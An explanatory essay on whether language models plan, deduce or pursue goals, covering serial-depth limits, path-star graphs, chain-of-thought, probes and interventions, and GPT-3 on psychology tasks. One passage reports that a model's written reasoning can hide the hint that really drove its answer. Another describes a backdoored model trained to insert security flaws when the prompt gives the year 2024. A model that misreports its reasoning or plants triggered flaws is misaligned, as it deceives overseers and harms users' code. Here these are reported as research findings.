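Byrnes's main argument in 2020 was that GPT-3 can't spend longer on a harder token. It uses the same 96 transformer layers whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard problem, while a programmer who can't find the mistake in a line of code can keep looking at it. Byrnes thought this limit would matter most for invention. A new gadget might depend on 500 insights, many of which make sense only to someone who already has the earlier ones. GPT-3 could write an idea down and read it back in, but he guessed that it might then use 30 layers just to recover the idea, leaving too few to build on it.

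One reader asked why 66 layers would not be enough, and what would happen in a larger model. Byrnes agreed that more layers would allow more steps, but still expected a limit. He had published the argument with "very low confidence", and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume he still held it.

The limit does exist, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on it. They count the simple operations that have to happen one after another when everything that can happen at the same time does. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. By this measure, a forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes at most

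11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

steps, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. A longer prompt therefore gives the network much more to do in parallel but hardly any more to do in sequence.

Each of these steps is a single addition or multiplication, so the total doesn't show how many deductions would fit into a pass. The total is also an upper bound, and a better calculation might show that the same network needs fewer steps. The bound does rule out sufficiently long sequential work in one pass, though a short plan could still fit easily. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention one kind of planning that probably requires too many sequential steps, the general problem of choosing actions whose results are uncertain. Under widely believed mathematical conjectures, no circuit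 with very few sequential steps can solve all such problems.

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and his team at Microsoft Research tested GPT-4 and attributed some of its failures to having to write from left to right. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes an example from a talk Bubeck gave at MIT. The team gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106.

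The task is to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total becomes 106, an increase of 14. Changing the 4 moves the total in steps of 7, so raising it by two to 6 works: 7 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 106. Changing the 7 moves the total in steps of 4, and changing either 8 moves it in steps of 8, but neither 4 nor 8 divides 14. A model that answers by writing out the new equation has to produce "7 × 6" before it has written any of this working. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. It also failed to write a sensible poem whose last line was its first line in reverse. Its first line was "I heard his voice across the crowd", so its last had to be "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

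Newport concluded that language models would never plan, however large they became, because their design is static and has no loop. A reader replied that this description holds only while the model produces a single token. Feeding each token back in creates a loop, so a user can ask ChatGPT to write a plan and then carry it out. The reader is right about how the system works, and "never" was too strong. A shortage of layers also seems unlikely to explain GPT-4's mistake, since the puzzle needs little more than a subtraction and a few divisions. GPT-4 may never have learned to do these calculations before it starts writing.

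### A shortcut in place of a plan

Another familiar argument against language models is that their mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model may have learned the right plan and only made mistakes carrying it out, so a program that checked its work and backtracked could correct them. They designed a very simple planning problem to test a worse possibility, that training might never teach the model the plan at all.

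The problem uses a path-star graph, in which several paths lead outwards from one central point. Each point has a number. In a small example with two paths, one runs 29, 12, 6, 59, 2 and the other runs 29, 40, 17, 8, 33. The network receives the eight links between neighbouring points (6–59, 29–40, 59–2 and so on) in random order, followed by the start, 29, and the goal, 2. It has to write the path from start to goal.

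The only decision is whether to go to 12 or 40 first. The two look equally good from the start, but the problem is easy to solve by working backward from the end, 2. The link to 2 comes from 59, the link to 59 from 6, and the link to 6 from 12, so the first move must be to 12. This is a small example of planning, because the first move depends on where the path ends.

Training on correct text changes the problem the network is trained to solve. The network predicts each token from the correct path up to that point, even if it would have written a different path itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

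| Token to predict | Path it is given | Easiest way to predict the token |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | Trace the path back from 2 |
| 6 | 29, 12 | Find the link that starts at 12 |
| 59 | 29, 12, 6 | Find the link that starts at 6 |
| 2 | 29, 12, 6, 59 | Find the link that starts at 59 |

The network soon learns to look up the next link, which is simple. After that, it can learn to trace the path back only from predicting the first move, and tracing back is very hard to learn in small stages. It takes several look-ups in a row, and a single wrong one usually ruins the answer. If the network had ten candidate operations for each of three look-ups, only one of the 1,000 combinations would work, and a network that had two of the three right would do no better than guessing.

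Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these problems. The networks included a small transformer, Mamba (which has a different design), and the large version of GPT-2, which had already been trained on ordinary text. The networks fit their training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as they would have by guessing, half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. To confirm the explanation, the researchers put a random first move into the networks' answers. In almost every case, the network followed that path to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

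The networks were capable of solving the problem. When the researchers trained them to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even small networks learned it, because each step then took a single look-up. In another version, the researchers hid the correct path during training, so the network had to predict all of it from the graph alone. Networks usually failed to learn this, but they succeeded on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the points nearest the goal first. The original failure therefore came from the training method. Learning to trace the path back would have reduced prediction errors in training, but no series of small improvements led to that skill. This is a serious gap in the argument that a network will learn to plan because planning would help it predict.

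It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn how the ending follows from the conflict and backstory, but not that the author had to think of the backstory before writing the conflict. The model would then write dull stories with contrived endings, though they did not test this. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) replied that the claim is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. He found the same failure on graphs with only nine points, the size of the example above, but small changes allowed the network to learn the problem with otherwise standard training. One was to hide or scramble some of the earlier points in the path during training, so that the network had to follow two or three links at a time. This gave it practice at parts of the long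 look-up before it needed the whole. Keeping each path's links in order, while still mixing the paths together, also helped.

Ordinary text gives a network far more of this kind of practice than a single type of graph does. It contains easy problems as well as hard ones, and people often explain a decision by working back from the goal. Researchers have sometimes found that models trained on it choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, so models don't always learn the shortcut instead of planning. But each of Frydenlund's methods worked less well as the paths became longer or more numerous, and other researchers have had the same trouble with larger graphs. I think the path-star result is good evidence that training on prediction can fail to teach planning to a network capable of it, but it does little to show that such training always fails.

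### Writing the steps down

A model can get around the limit on sequential steps in a single pass by writing out its reasoning. The last layer's output determines a token, which goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on it. For a model like Gemma 3 27B, writing 1,000 tokens before the answer raises the upper bound on sequential steps from about 11,600 to more than 11 million.

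He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this on a problem where mathematicians know how much a fixed number of sequential steps can achieve. The problem involves five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, each chosen from the same 60 rearrangements. The task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. A person can do this easily by writing down the order of the cups after each instruction. But as the list grows, no computation with a fixed number of sequential steps can do better than chance (one in 60). The researchers trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 instructions. The transformers that learned to write the running result solved lists of every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Those that had to answer at once solved short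 lists but failed when the lists were too long for their number of layers.

*The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, cites an experiment in which a later version of GPT-3 solved 17.7 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems, and 78.7 per cent when the prompt also encouraged it to work step by step. The added encouragement contained no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of the individual steps.

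Buckner also describes an explanation from Prystawski, Li and Goodman that bears on deduction. A model learns mostly from things that appear near each other in text. If some pages say which county a village is in, and others say which river floods that county, the model may never have seen the village and the river together. When the model writes the county's name, it has a link to both. It can then reach a conclusion that wasn't in its training text, although it might do this by following strong associations rather than by grasping that the conclusion must be true.

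A model that has only learned to predict text writes out its working when the text so far makes this likely. Reinforcement learning made writing out the working routine. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and other companies soon followed. In one common method, called GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the others less probable, in proportion to these differences. If checking a result or trying another approach leads to more right answers, the model will do it more often, without anyone having to show it how.

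This kind of training also avoids the conditions that caused trouble on the path-star graph. The model continues its own text and nothing corrects a wrong first move, so the move leads to a wrong answer and a low score. With room to write before answering, the model could also list the path from the goal back to the start, the order that Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks learned easily.

Reasoning models have made large gains on planning tests, but they learned from the results of their own attempts as well as from text, so their success can't show what prediction alone would have produced. Training on prediction still contributed much to that success. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the steps these models write out less than the original training on human text did, though they think this may change if companies do much more reasoning training.

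People talk themselves through problems too. Buckner draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that small children talk to themselves because it helps them. A child learning to tie shoelaces has to remember the order of the movements and keep paying attention until the knot is done, and a rhyme about rabbit ears helps with both. In Vygotsky's account, this talk later becomes muttering and then silent inner speech. Inner speech is still useful to adults, who find it harder to work out which way they are facing in a room while repeating a sentence.

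On this view, a language model is more like a mind's inner voice than a whole mind, and Buckner would connect it to other parts that handle memory, perception and goals. Tree of Thoughts works partly in this way. Buckner describes it playing the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 proposes possible first operations and judges which of them could still lead to 24, while an ordinary search program keeps the best five and prompts GPT-4 for the next operation. This raised GPT-4's success rate from 7.3 to 74 per cent. Because the search program is a separate part for planning, the result is better evidence of what the combination can do than of what GPT-4 can do alone.

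A standard transformer depends more on its tokens than people do on inner speech. Some people report having almost no inner speech and can still reason, as could the two men with severe aphasia who found rules in lists of digits. People evidently have other ways to carry a result from one step of thought to the next, whereas a standard transformer has to put the result into a token once the work no longer fits into a single pass.

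### Whether the written steps do the work

A model might write plausible reasoning steps but find its answer some other way. To test whether reasoning models do this, He and colleagues had open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write out their reasoning on two sets of competition mathematics problems, then altered that reasoning before the models answered. Erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. When the researchers kept only the first part of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

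Shuffling the sentences made no difference because the researchers did it after the model had finished the sequential work. The model then only had to find the answer in the text, which it can do in one pass. The order mattered while the model was writing, because each step depended on earlier ones. There is a proof that no transformer can solve the cups problem without written steps once the list is long enough. Nobody has a similar proof for competition problems, so the result there shows only that these particular models needed the steps.

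The steps a model writes can help it reach an answer and still misrepresent how it got there. A model might choose an answer because the question hinted at it, then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. He and colleagues cite experiments in which models often failed to state the true reasons for their answers. The researchers' own proofs require only that the text carry information from one pass to the next, so it need not explain the answer truthfully or even be readable. A model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what it may have computed than of why it gave its answer.

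Meaningless text can also help. Buckner describes an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which transformers learned to write rows of dots before answering. They scored between 94 and 100 per cent on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without the dots. Each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate, so it can do more in parallel. But a dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots can therefore help with a problem that splits into many small parts, but not with tracking the cups through a long list of instructions.

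Recent models can solve many problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was tested on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American competitions for middle-school pupils. It solved 45 per cent when it had to answer at once and 91 per cent when it had room to reason. The first score rose to 51 per cent when the model had to read the numbers from 1 to 300 before answering, or when the problem was repeated. The score rose whether or not the model was told that the extra text was there to help, which suggests that it used the additional positions to calculate. Language models from before 2024 gained nothing from such filler unless they had special training.

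When Claude Opus 4.5 saw each problem five times, it solved about half of those that would take a good high-school contestant three or four minutes. The model estimated these times itself, so they are rough. Many of the problems needed only basic algebra and a lot of arithmetic, and some may have appeared in its training text. However, its success rate fell steadily as the problems got harder, which would be surprising if it had just memorised the answers. A person would normally need several lines of working for such a problem. Claude did any working inside its layers, and we cannot tell from its answers alone whether that working resembled a person's.

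## What evidence would show that a model plans, deduces or seeks a goal?

Researchers can't tell from a right answer how a model reached it, so they also study its internal activity, the numbers its layers compute during a forward pass. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, sorts the evidence into three kinds: how a model does on tests, what information its internal activity holds, and how its output changes when someone alters that activity.

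Othello-GPT is a rare case with all three kinds of evidence. Researchers trained this small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, but it might have done so from patterns in the lists, without tracking the pieces. The researchers therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, and recovered the contents of every square. That probe was complex enough that it might have worked out the board itself, but other researchers later got the same result with a simpler one by labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When researchers changed the network's activity so that one piece appeared to have flipped, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given had not changed.

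This is good evidence that the network keeps a record of the board and uses it. It isn't evidence of planning, because a player can know where every piece is without thinking about the next turn.

### Success on new tasks

If the claim is about behaviour, test results can settle it only when the problems are new to the model. Training text from the web often includes test questions with their answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a single copy of a test in that text can inflate a model's score. Rewording the questions may not be enough, because a model can adapt an answer it has seen to a similar problem, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

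Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that learned from taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when researchers introduced unlikely, though valid, detours. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. Testing the model only on ordinary rides would have suggested that it had learned an accurate map of the city.

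Correct answers to new problems don't show how a model reached them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her group gave people and three reasoning models puzzles in which they had to work out from a few examples how a coloured grid changes. When people got the final grid right, they also stated the rule the designer intended about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. The models read the grids as text in which arbitrary numbers stood for colours, and some of their other rules relied on properties of those numbers.

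*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's outputs are evidence of an ability by building a system that plainly lacks that ability and seeing whether it can produce the same outputs. If it can, the outputs are not good evidence of the ability.

### Reading information with a probe

To make a probe, researchers run a model on many inputs, record its internal activity, and label each recording with the fact they are looking for, such as the word the model later wrote. They fit the probe to some of the recordings and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds the results.

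A flexible probe can do well just by memorising each word's label. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a control for this, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. If a probe scored 90 per cent on real labels and 85 per cent on arbitrary ones, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and its high score would be weak evidence about the model.

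Researchers can also look for information about later tokens in text where they don't expect to find it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, but the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token was. Probes for the last word of a rhyming couplet did much better, even before the model had started that line. The models' activity therefore held more information about later tokens when they had a rhyme to complete than it did in ordinary text.

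Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could read a property with high accuracy even when the artificial tasks did not require it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain one way this can happen. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for one recognisable concept. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so a feature it learns for one position can also appear at another, where it does not help predict the next token.

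Information about later tokens can also be a by-product of predicting the present one, if the same information happens to be useful for both. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) concluded that this was mostly the case in GPT-2, but found signs that larger models do some computation specifically for later tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model's internal activity reveals about later tokens in general, but this too is a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form the probe can't read.

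### Changing the internal activity

In an intervention, researchers deliberately change a model's internal activity to see what the change causes. This can reveal differences between models that a probe does not detect. Ma and Rui could use a probe to read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model from each of three families, but replacing the activity there redirected the rhyme in only one of the three models.

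One kind of intervention removes information. Let h be the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one point, and let w be the weights that a linear probe uses to detect, say, whether a noun is plural. Researchers remove the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

Suppose the model's hidden state h is (3, 1) and the probe's weights w are (1, 1). Then h·w is 4 and w·w is 2, so we subtract 2w, or (2, 2), from h, which leaves (1, −1). The dot product of this vector with w is zero, so the probe can no longer tell whether the noun is plural. If the model now writes "the dogs is", it was probably using the removed information. This is the idea behind *Amnesic Probing* (2020).

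Researchers can also add a direction to the model's activity (steering) or copy activity from one run into another (patching). Removing information tests whether the model needs it, while adding or copying information tests whether it is enough to change the output.

Damage to almost any part of a network can change what it writes, so an intervention is convincing only if it changes the behaviour in question, leaves other behaviour alone, and has an effect that equally large changes to randomly chosen features don't have. If removing information has no effect, the model may still have been using it, because it may hold another copy or reach the answer another way. Barez and colleagues also warn that removal is often imperfect and may leave some of the information behind or disturb something else. All of these methods require access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually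 don't have for the most capable models.

### When a later word counts as planned

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on a model's activity at the end of a prompt, before the model began its response. The probes could predict features of the whole response, such as its length or which character would appear in a story. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan their responses.

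Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that being able to predict a model's later output from its activity doesn't show that the model planned that output. They imagine a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone who can detect a 6 in its activity can predict that it will print 12 three steps later. But the model only has to add 2 each time, so it can reach 12 without having represented 12 in advance or chosen anything in order to get there.

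An intervention alone could mislead researchers here too. If they changed the model's record of the current number from 6 to 7, it would presumably continue with 9, 11 and 13. Every later number would change, but the model would not have planned any of them.

Latent planning is planning that a model carries out in its internal activity without writing it down. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model does this only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

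- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later, after at least one other token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". If it already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", the forward condition is met. But "is" would be a likely next word whatever the capital was called, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't help produce it. If so, the backward condition fails, and the model has only recalled a fact one word early.

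In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun. If weakening the model's representation of "accountant" makes "an" less likely, the model was preparing for a word it had not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen found this in some of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. This is a very small plan, and a model can meet both conditions without comparing any alternatives, whereas the lieutenant at the highway sign compared several.

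Hanna and Ameisen also repeated one of Dong's experiments with an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced the activity at that point in every layer with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the animal from that other prompt appeared less than 10 per cent of the time.

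The models may have stored the choice at several points in the prompt, in which case changing only one of them would not be enough. But the sentences also gave little sign of preparation. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, a description that would fit almost any animal.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose a different definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They start with a feature that directly promotes a particular later token. For this to count as planning, suppressing the feature early on must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the later one, and remove the later token from the text. In one example, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, which required the number 1. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote a comma eight tokens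 before the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

Both definitions require a representation of the later word and an effect on the words before it. Nainani's version is easier to automate, because a program can check whether the intervening words changed without judging whether they prepared for the later word. That check also makes the definition looser, because suppressing a feature might send the text in another direction, changing the intervening words and removing the later one even if the original words had not prepared for it.

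Nainani's definition is stricter in another respect. Read literally, it excludes "an accountant" because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" to change. It excludes "The capital of Texas is Austin" for the same reason. Nainani and colleagues call it "improvisation" when a feature affects a word only just before the model writes it. They leave a case undecided if the later word was already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

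### Memory, cues and outside help

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Mitchell recounts how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been using people's expressions to tell when to stop. A language model may likewise succeed because it got help from the prompt or a tool, because it memorised the answer, or because it responded to a surface cue that happens to go with the right answer.

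A model may produce a good plan because it has read that plan before. Researchers can check for this with an obfuscated task, in which they replace the meaningful names with random strings but keep the logical structure. A lower score on this task doesn't prove that the model was relying on memory, because strange names can make a problem harder even for someone who is planning. A model may also pick the right first move without planning if that move seems to lead straight towards the goal, so a fair test includes problems in which the move that looks most direct leads to a dead end.

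Models often get outside help in planning tests, either from a search program, as in Tree of Thoughts, or from a checker that points out mistakes. Researchers can run the model without the search program, or give it the same number of attempts without telling it what went wrong. If it then fails, the ability belongs to the combination of model and helper. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that such an ability can still be real, much as people think better with a notebook.

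A model may accept the conclusion of an argument because it has read that the conclusion is true. To rule this out, researchers can write premises about invented things, like the teps in Kean's syllogisms, or premises that lead to false conclusions. They can control for cues in the wording by pairing a valid argument with an invalid one that uses almost the same words. For example, if the pharmacy shuts on Sundays and today is Sunday, then the pharmacy is shut today. But if the pharmacy shuts on Sundays and is shut today, it doesn't follow that today is Sunday, because the pharmacy may be closed for a holiday. A model that accepts both arguments is not judging whether the conclusion follows.

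A model can also get an answer right partly because the answer is a likely piece of text. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It got 51 per cent right when the message was a likely sentence but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding rule was the same. Reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. Worked examples in the prompt can also show the model which answer to give, so researchers should vary or remove them. If the model translates the problem and passes the premises to a logic program, the program does the deduction.

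Goal-seeking may be the easiest of the three to imitate, because stories are full of characters who want things and act to get them. To rule out a remembered story, researchers need an unfamiliar situation in which the model has to learn what each action does. A cue can also trigger behaviour that looks purposeful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Training had tied the flaws directly to the year, although the model could look like an agent waiting for its chance. One test would be to keep the year the same and change what the flaws would achieve, much as outcome devaluation experiments change the value of a rat's food. If the model still inserted flaws when they served no purpose, it would be responding to the date.

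The prompt may also contain the goal. This doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour, since an employee can pursue a goal that a manager has set. But if the software around a model repeats the goal at every step, researchers have to remove the reminders to find out whether the model can keep to the goal without them.

### What a failure can prove

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that the babies might know the toy still exists but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements. Mitchell cites a similar result with small language models. The probabilities they gave to sentences showed that the models could distinguish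 good grammar from bad, but they did poorly on a task that required them to judge the grammar.

A model may have the relevant mechanism and still fail. Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often wrote "a" where they needed "an", although Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun in these models. The features were too weak to determine the output reliably. Multiplying their strength by five made the models much more likely to write "an", while doing the same to random features did not help.

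However, if every failure could be excused, nobody could ever show that a model lacks an ability. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Repeated failure is therefore good evidence against an ability if the model knows the rules, can give its answer in the required form and has enough room to write.

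The strongest evidence against planning would be that the model succeeds only when memory or cues can help. A claim of latent planning would also be doubtful if replacing every known representation of the later word left the earlier words unchanged. A model isn't deducing if it accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often when they are matched for wording and believability. Its behaviour isn't goal-directed if it stays the same when the action stops producing the result or when the result loses its value.

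The claim that a model never plans is easier to refute. One set of successes that persists under the controls is enough, though it doesn't show that the model usually plans.

The structure reading requires evidence that an ability has its own part of the network. In a model, the equivalent of the evidence from the two men with aphasia would be a component whose removal disrupts planning across many tasks but leaves ordinary text prediction intact. Finding features that take part in planning isn't enough, because those Hanna and Ameisen found seemed to represent the coming word in any context.

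The table applies these tests to the critics' claim that a language model lacks an ability that people have.

| Reading of the claim | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the model can't do the task | It fails repeatedly on new problems under suitable conditions | It succeeds reliably on new problems without outside help |
| Procedure: the model does the task by another method | Its success disappears when memory and cues can't help, or its behaviour ignores changes that should matter | Its success survives the controls, and changing the internal plan, premise or goal changes its behaviour as expected |
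| Structure: the model has no separate part for the ability | The parts involved also do ordinary text prediction | Removing one part disrupts the ability across many tasks but leaves ordinary text prediction intact |

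## How did GPT-3 do on tests made for people?

Psychologists have long designed experiments in which two ways of solving a problem lead to different choices. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 a set of these experiments, as they would a human participant. They used Davinci, the largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered, mostly at temperature 0. By 2022 OpenAI had trained some versions of Davinci further to follow instructions, so the results may not describe the 2020 model, which was trained only to predict text.

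### Famous problems, slightly changed

The tests began with twelve short problems from the psychology literature. GPT-3 solved six, and its six mistakes were ones people commonly make. In one problem, Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active. GPT-3 answered that she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. GPT-3 did better than most people on Wason's card problem, correctly choosing A and 7 from cards showing A, K, 4 and 7.

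These problems are famous, so GPT-3's training data may have included the answers, and small changes to the problems misled it. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, although nothing behind the K could break the rule. When they wrote that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, it still answered that the ball cost 10 cents. A person skimming might also miss that change, but someone who had worked out why the 7 matters would choose it whatever the order of the cards. GPT-3's first answer about the cards is therefore poor evidence of deduction.

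For the remaining experiments, Binz and Schulz generated new problems by computer, so GPT-3 couldn't have memorised the answers. In the simplest experiment, GPT-3 made more than 13,000 choices between two gambles described in words. It did better than chance but worse than people, while the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than chance. In the games that follow, the prompt also listed the results of earlier turns. GPT-3's parameters stayed fixed, so anything it learned about a game came from the text in its prompt.

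### Two slot machines

In the horizon task, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with uncertain payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four turns, and the player then has either one free turn or six. Sometimes the player has seen three payouts from one machine and only one from the other. With one turn left, the better choice is whichever machine looks better. With six left, trying the less familiar machine can be worthwhile, because the player can use a good result on the other five turns. People do this more often in longer games, which psychologists call directed exploration. This takes a little planning, because the first choice depends on how many more will follow.

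GPT-3 scored better than people, although unlike them it did not explore more in longer games. It lost an average of 2.72 points a turn compared with always picking the better machine, while people lost 3.24. It was no more likely to try the less familiar machine with six turns left than with one. People started the longer games worse than GPT-3, improved more, and finished about level. Binz and Schulz repeated the task with twelve combinations of story, currency and labels. GPT-3 beat people in eleven of them, but did not explore more in longer games in any of the twelve.

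### Spaceships and treasure

Binz and Schulz turned the two-step task that Daw's team had given to people into a story about space travel. The player picks a spaceship to planet X or planet Y instead of picking a symbol. The ship sometimes lands on the wrong planet, but wherever it lands, the player trades with an alien for treasure or junk. GPT-3 played 200 games of 20 rounds each.

As in Daw's version, the revealing rounds are those with a rare transition, such as choosing X but landing on Y. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice when such a round ended in treasure, and more likely to repeat it when the round ended in junk. Both results fit a model-based learner, which uses what it knows about the routes. In a second story, about a musician who travels by magic carpet and plays for genies, the first effect appeared again, but the second was too weak to distinguish from chance.

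GPT-3 tended to abandon a choice that had led to treasure by an unusual route, so its next choice depended on where the ship had landed as well as on what it had found. It was not just repeating rewarded choices, and it could not have copied its choices from a record of these games, because the results were new. This counts against the simplest form of the critics' claim, that GPT-3 stitches together text it has seen or continues with whatever accompanied success before. On the behaviour reading, GPT-3 could already do something that psychologists treat as a sign of deliberation in people.

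It is much less certain how GPT-3 did this. Daw and colleagues had published their task in 2011, and papers about it explain what a deliberate player does after an unlucky flight to a good planet. The carpet story also came from earlier work, Hare and Feher da Silva's 2020 experiment with people. GPT-3 may have learned the strategy from such papers and applied it to new results, much as the woman on her way to the airport could have followed her sister's list.

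A simpler rule, heading for the planet where treasure last turned up, also produces the same choices. A player can follow it without calculating anything from the odds of each route. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a habit of this kind that can closely imitate planning when the routes never change, and uses a version of the task in which they sometimes switch. In Binz and Schulz's story, the routes were fixed and the choices had the same names as the planets. After treasure turned up on planet Y, a program that picked the planet name that last appeared near the word "treasure" would also choose Y.

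Even if GPT-3 really used the routes, that would not show that it solved the task as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* describes the standard account of the task, in which a player adjusts the value of each option a little after every reward and has to remember the first choice until the outcome arrives. People rely less on their knowledge of the routes when something else occupies their memory. GPT-3 had the whole record in its prompt, so it could look up any earlier round.

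### Finding a substance and adding it

The causal reasoning task was about three substances, A, B and C, in wine casks. GPT-3 read 20 observations and a description of what causes what, then predicted how many of 20 new casks would contain C.

In one version, A produces both B and C. Finding B in a cask suggests that A is there, which makes C more likely. Pouring B in yourself gives you no evidence about A, so it should not change your prediction about C. In the other version, B produces A and A produces C, so finding B and adding B should lead to the same prediction. People see this difference.

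GPT-3 did fairly well on the first version. It gave the right predictions for adding B and raised its prediction for C when B was present, though it failed to lower it when B was absent. But it gave identical predictions for the second version, where they were wrong. It had apparently ignored the description of the causes, and Binz and Schulz concluded that its earlier success was probably accidental. This also makes it harder to credit GPT-3 with a general ability to build a model of a situation and reason from it, even if it did so in the spaceship game, because here it failed although the prompt spelled out the causal structure.

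Binz and Schulz were not surprised that GPT-3 failed at exploration and causal reasoning, since it had learned only from text. They recommended letting future models interact with the world.

### Marcus, Alexander and a five-year-old

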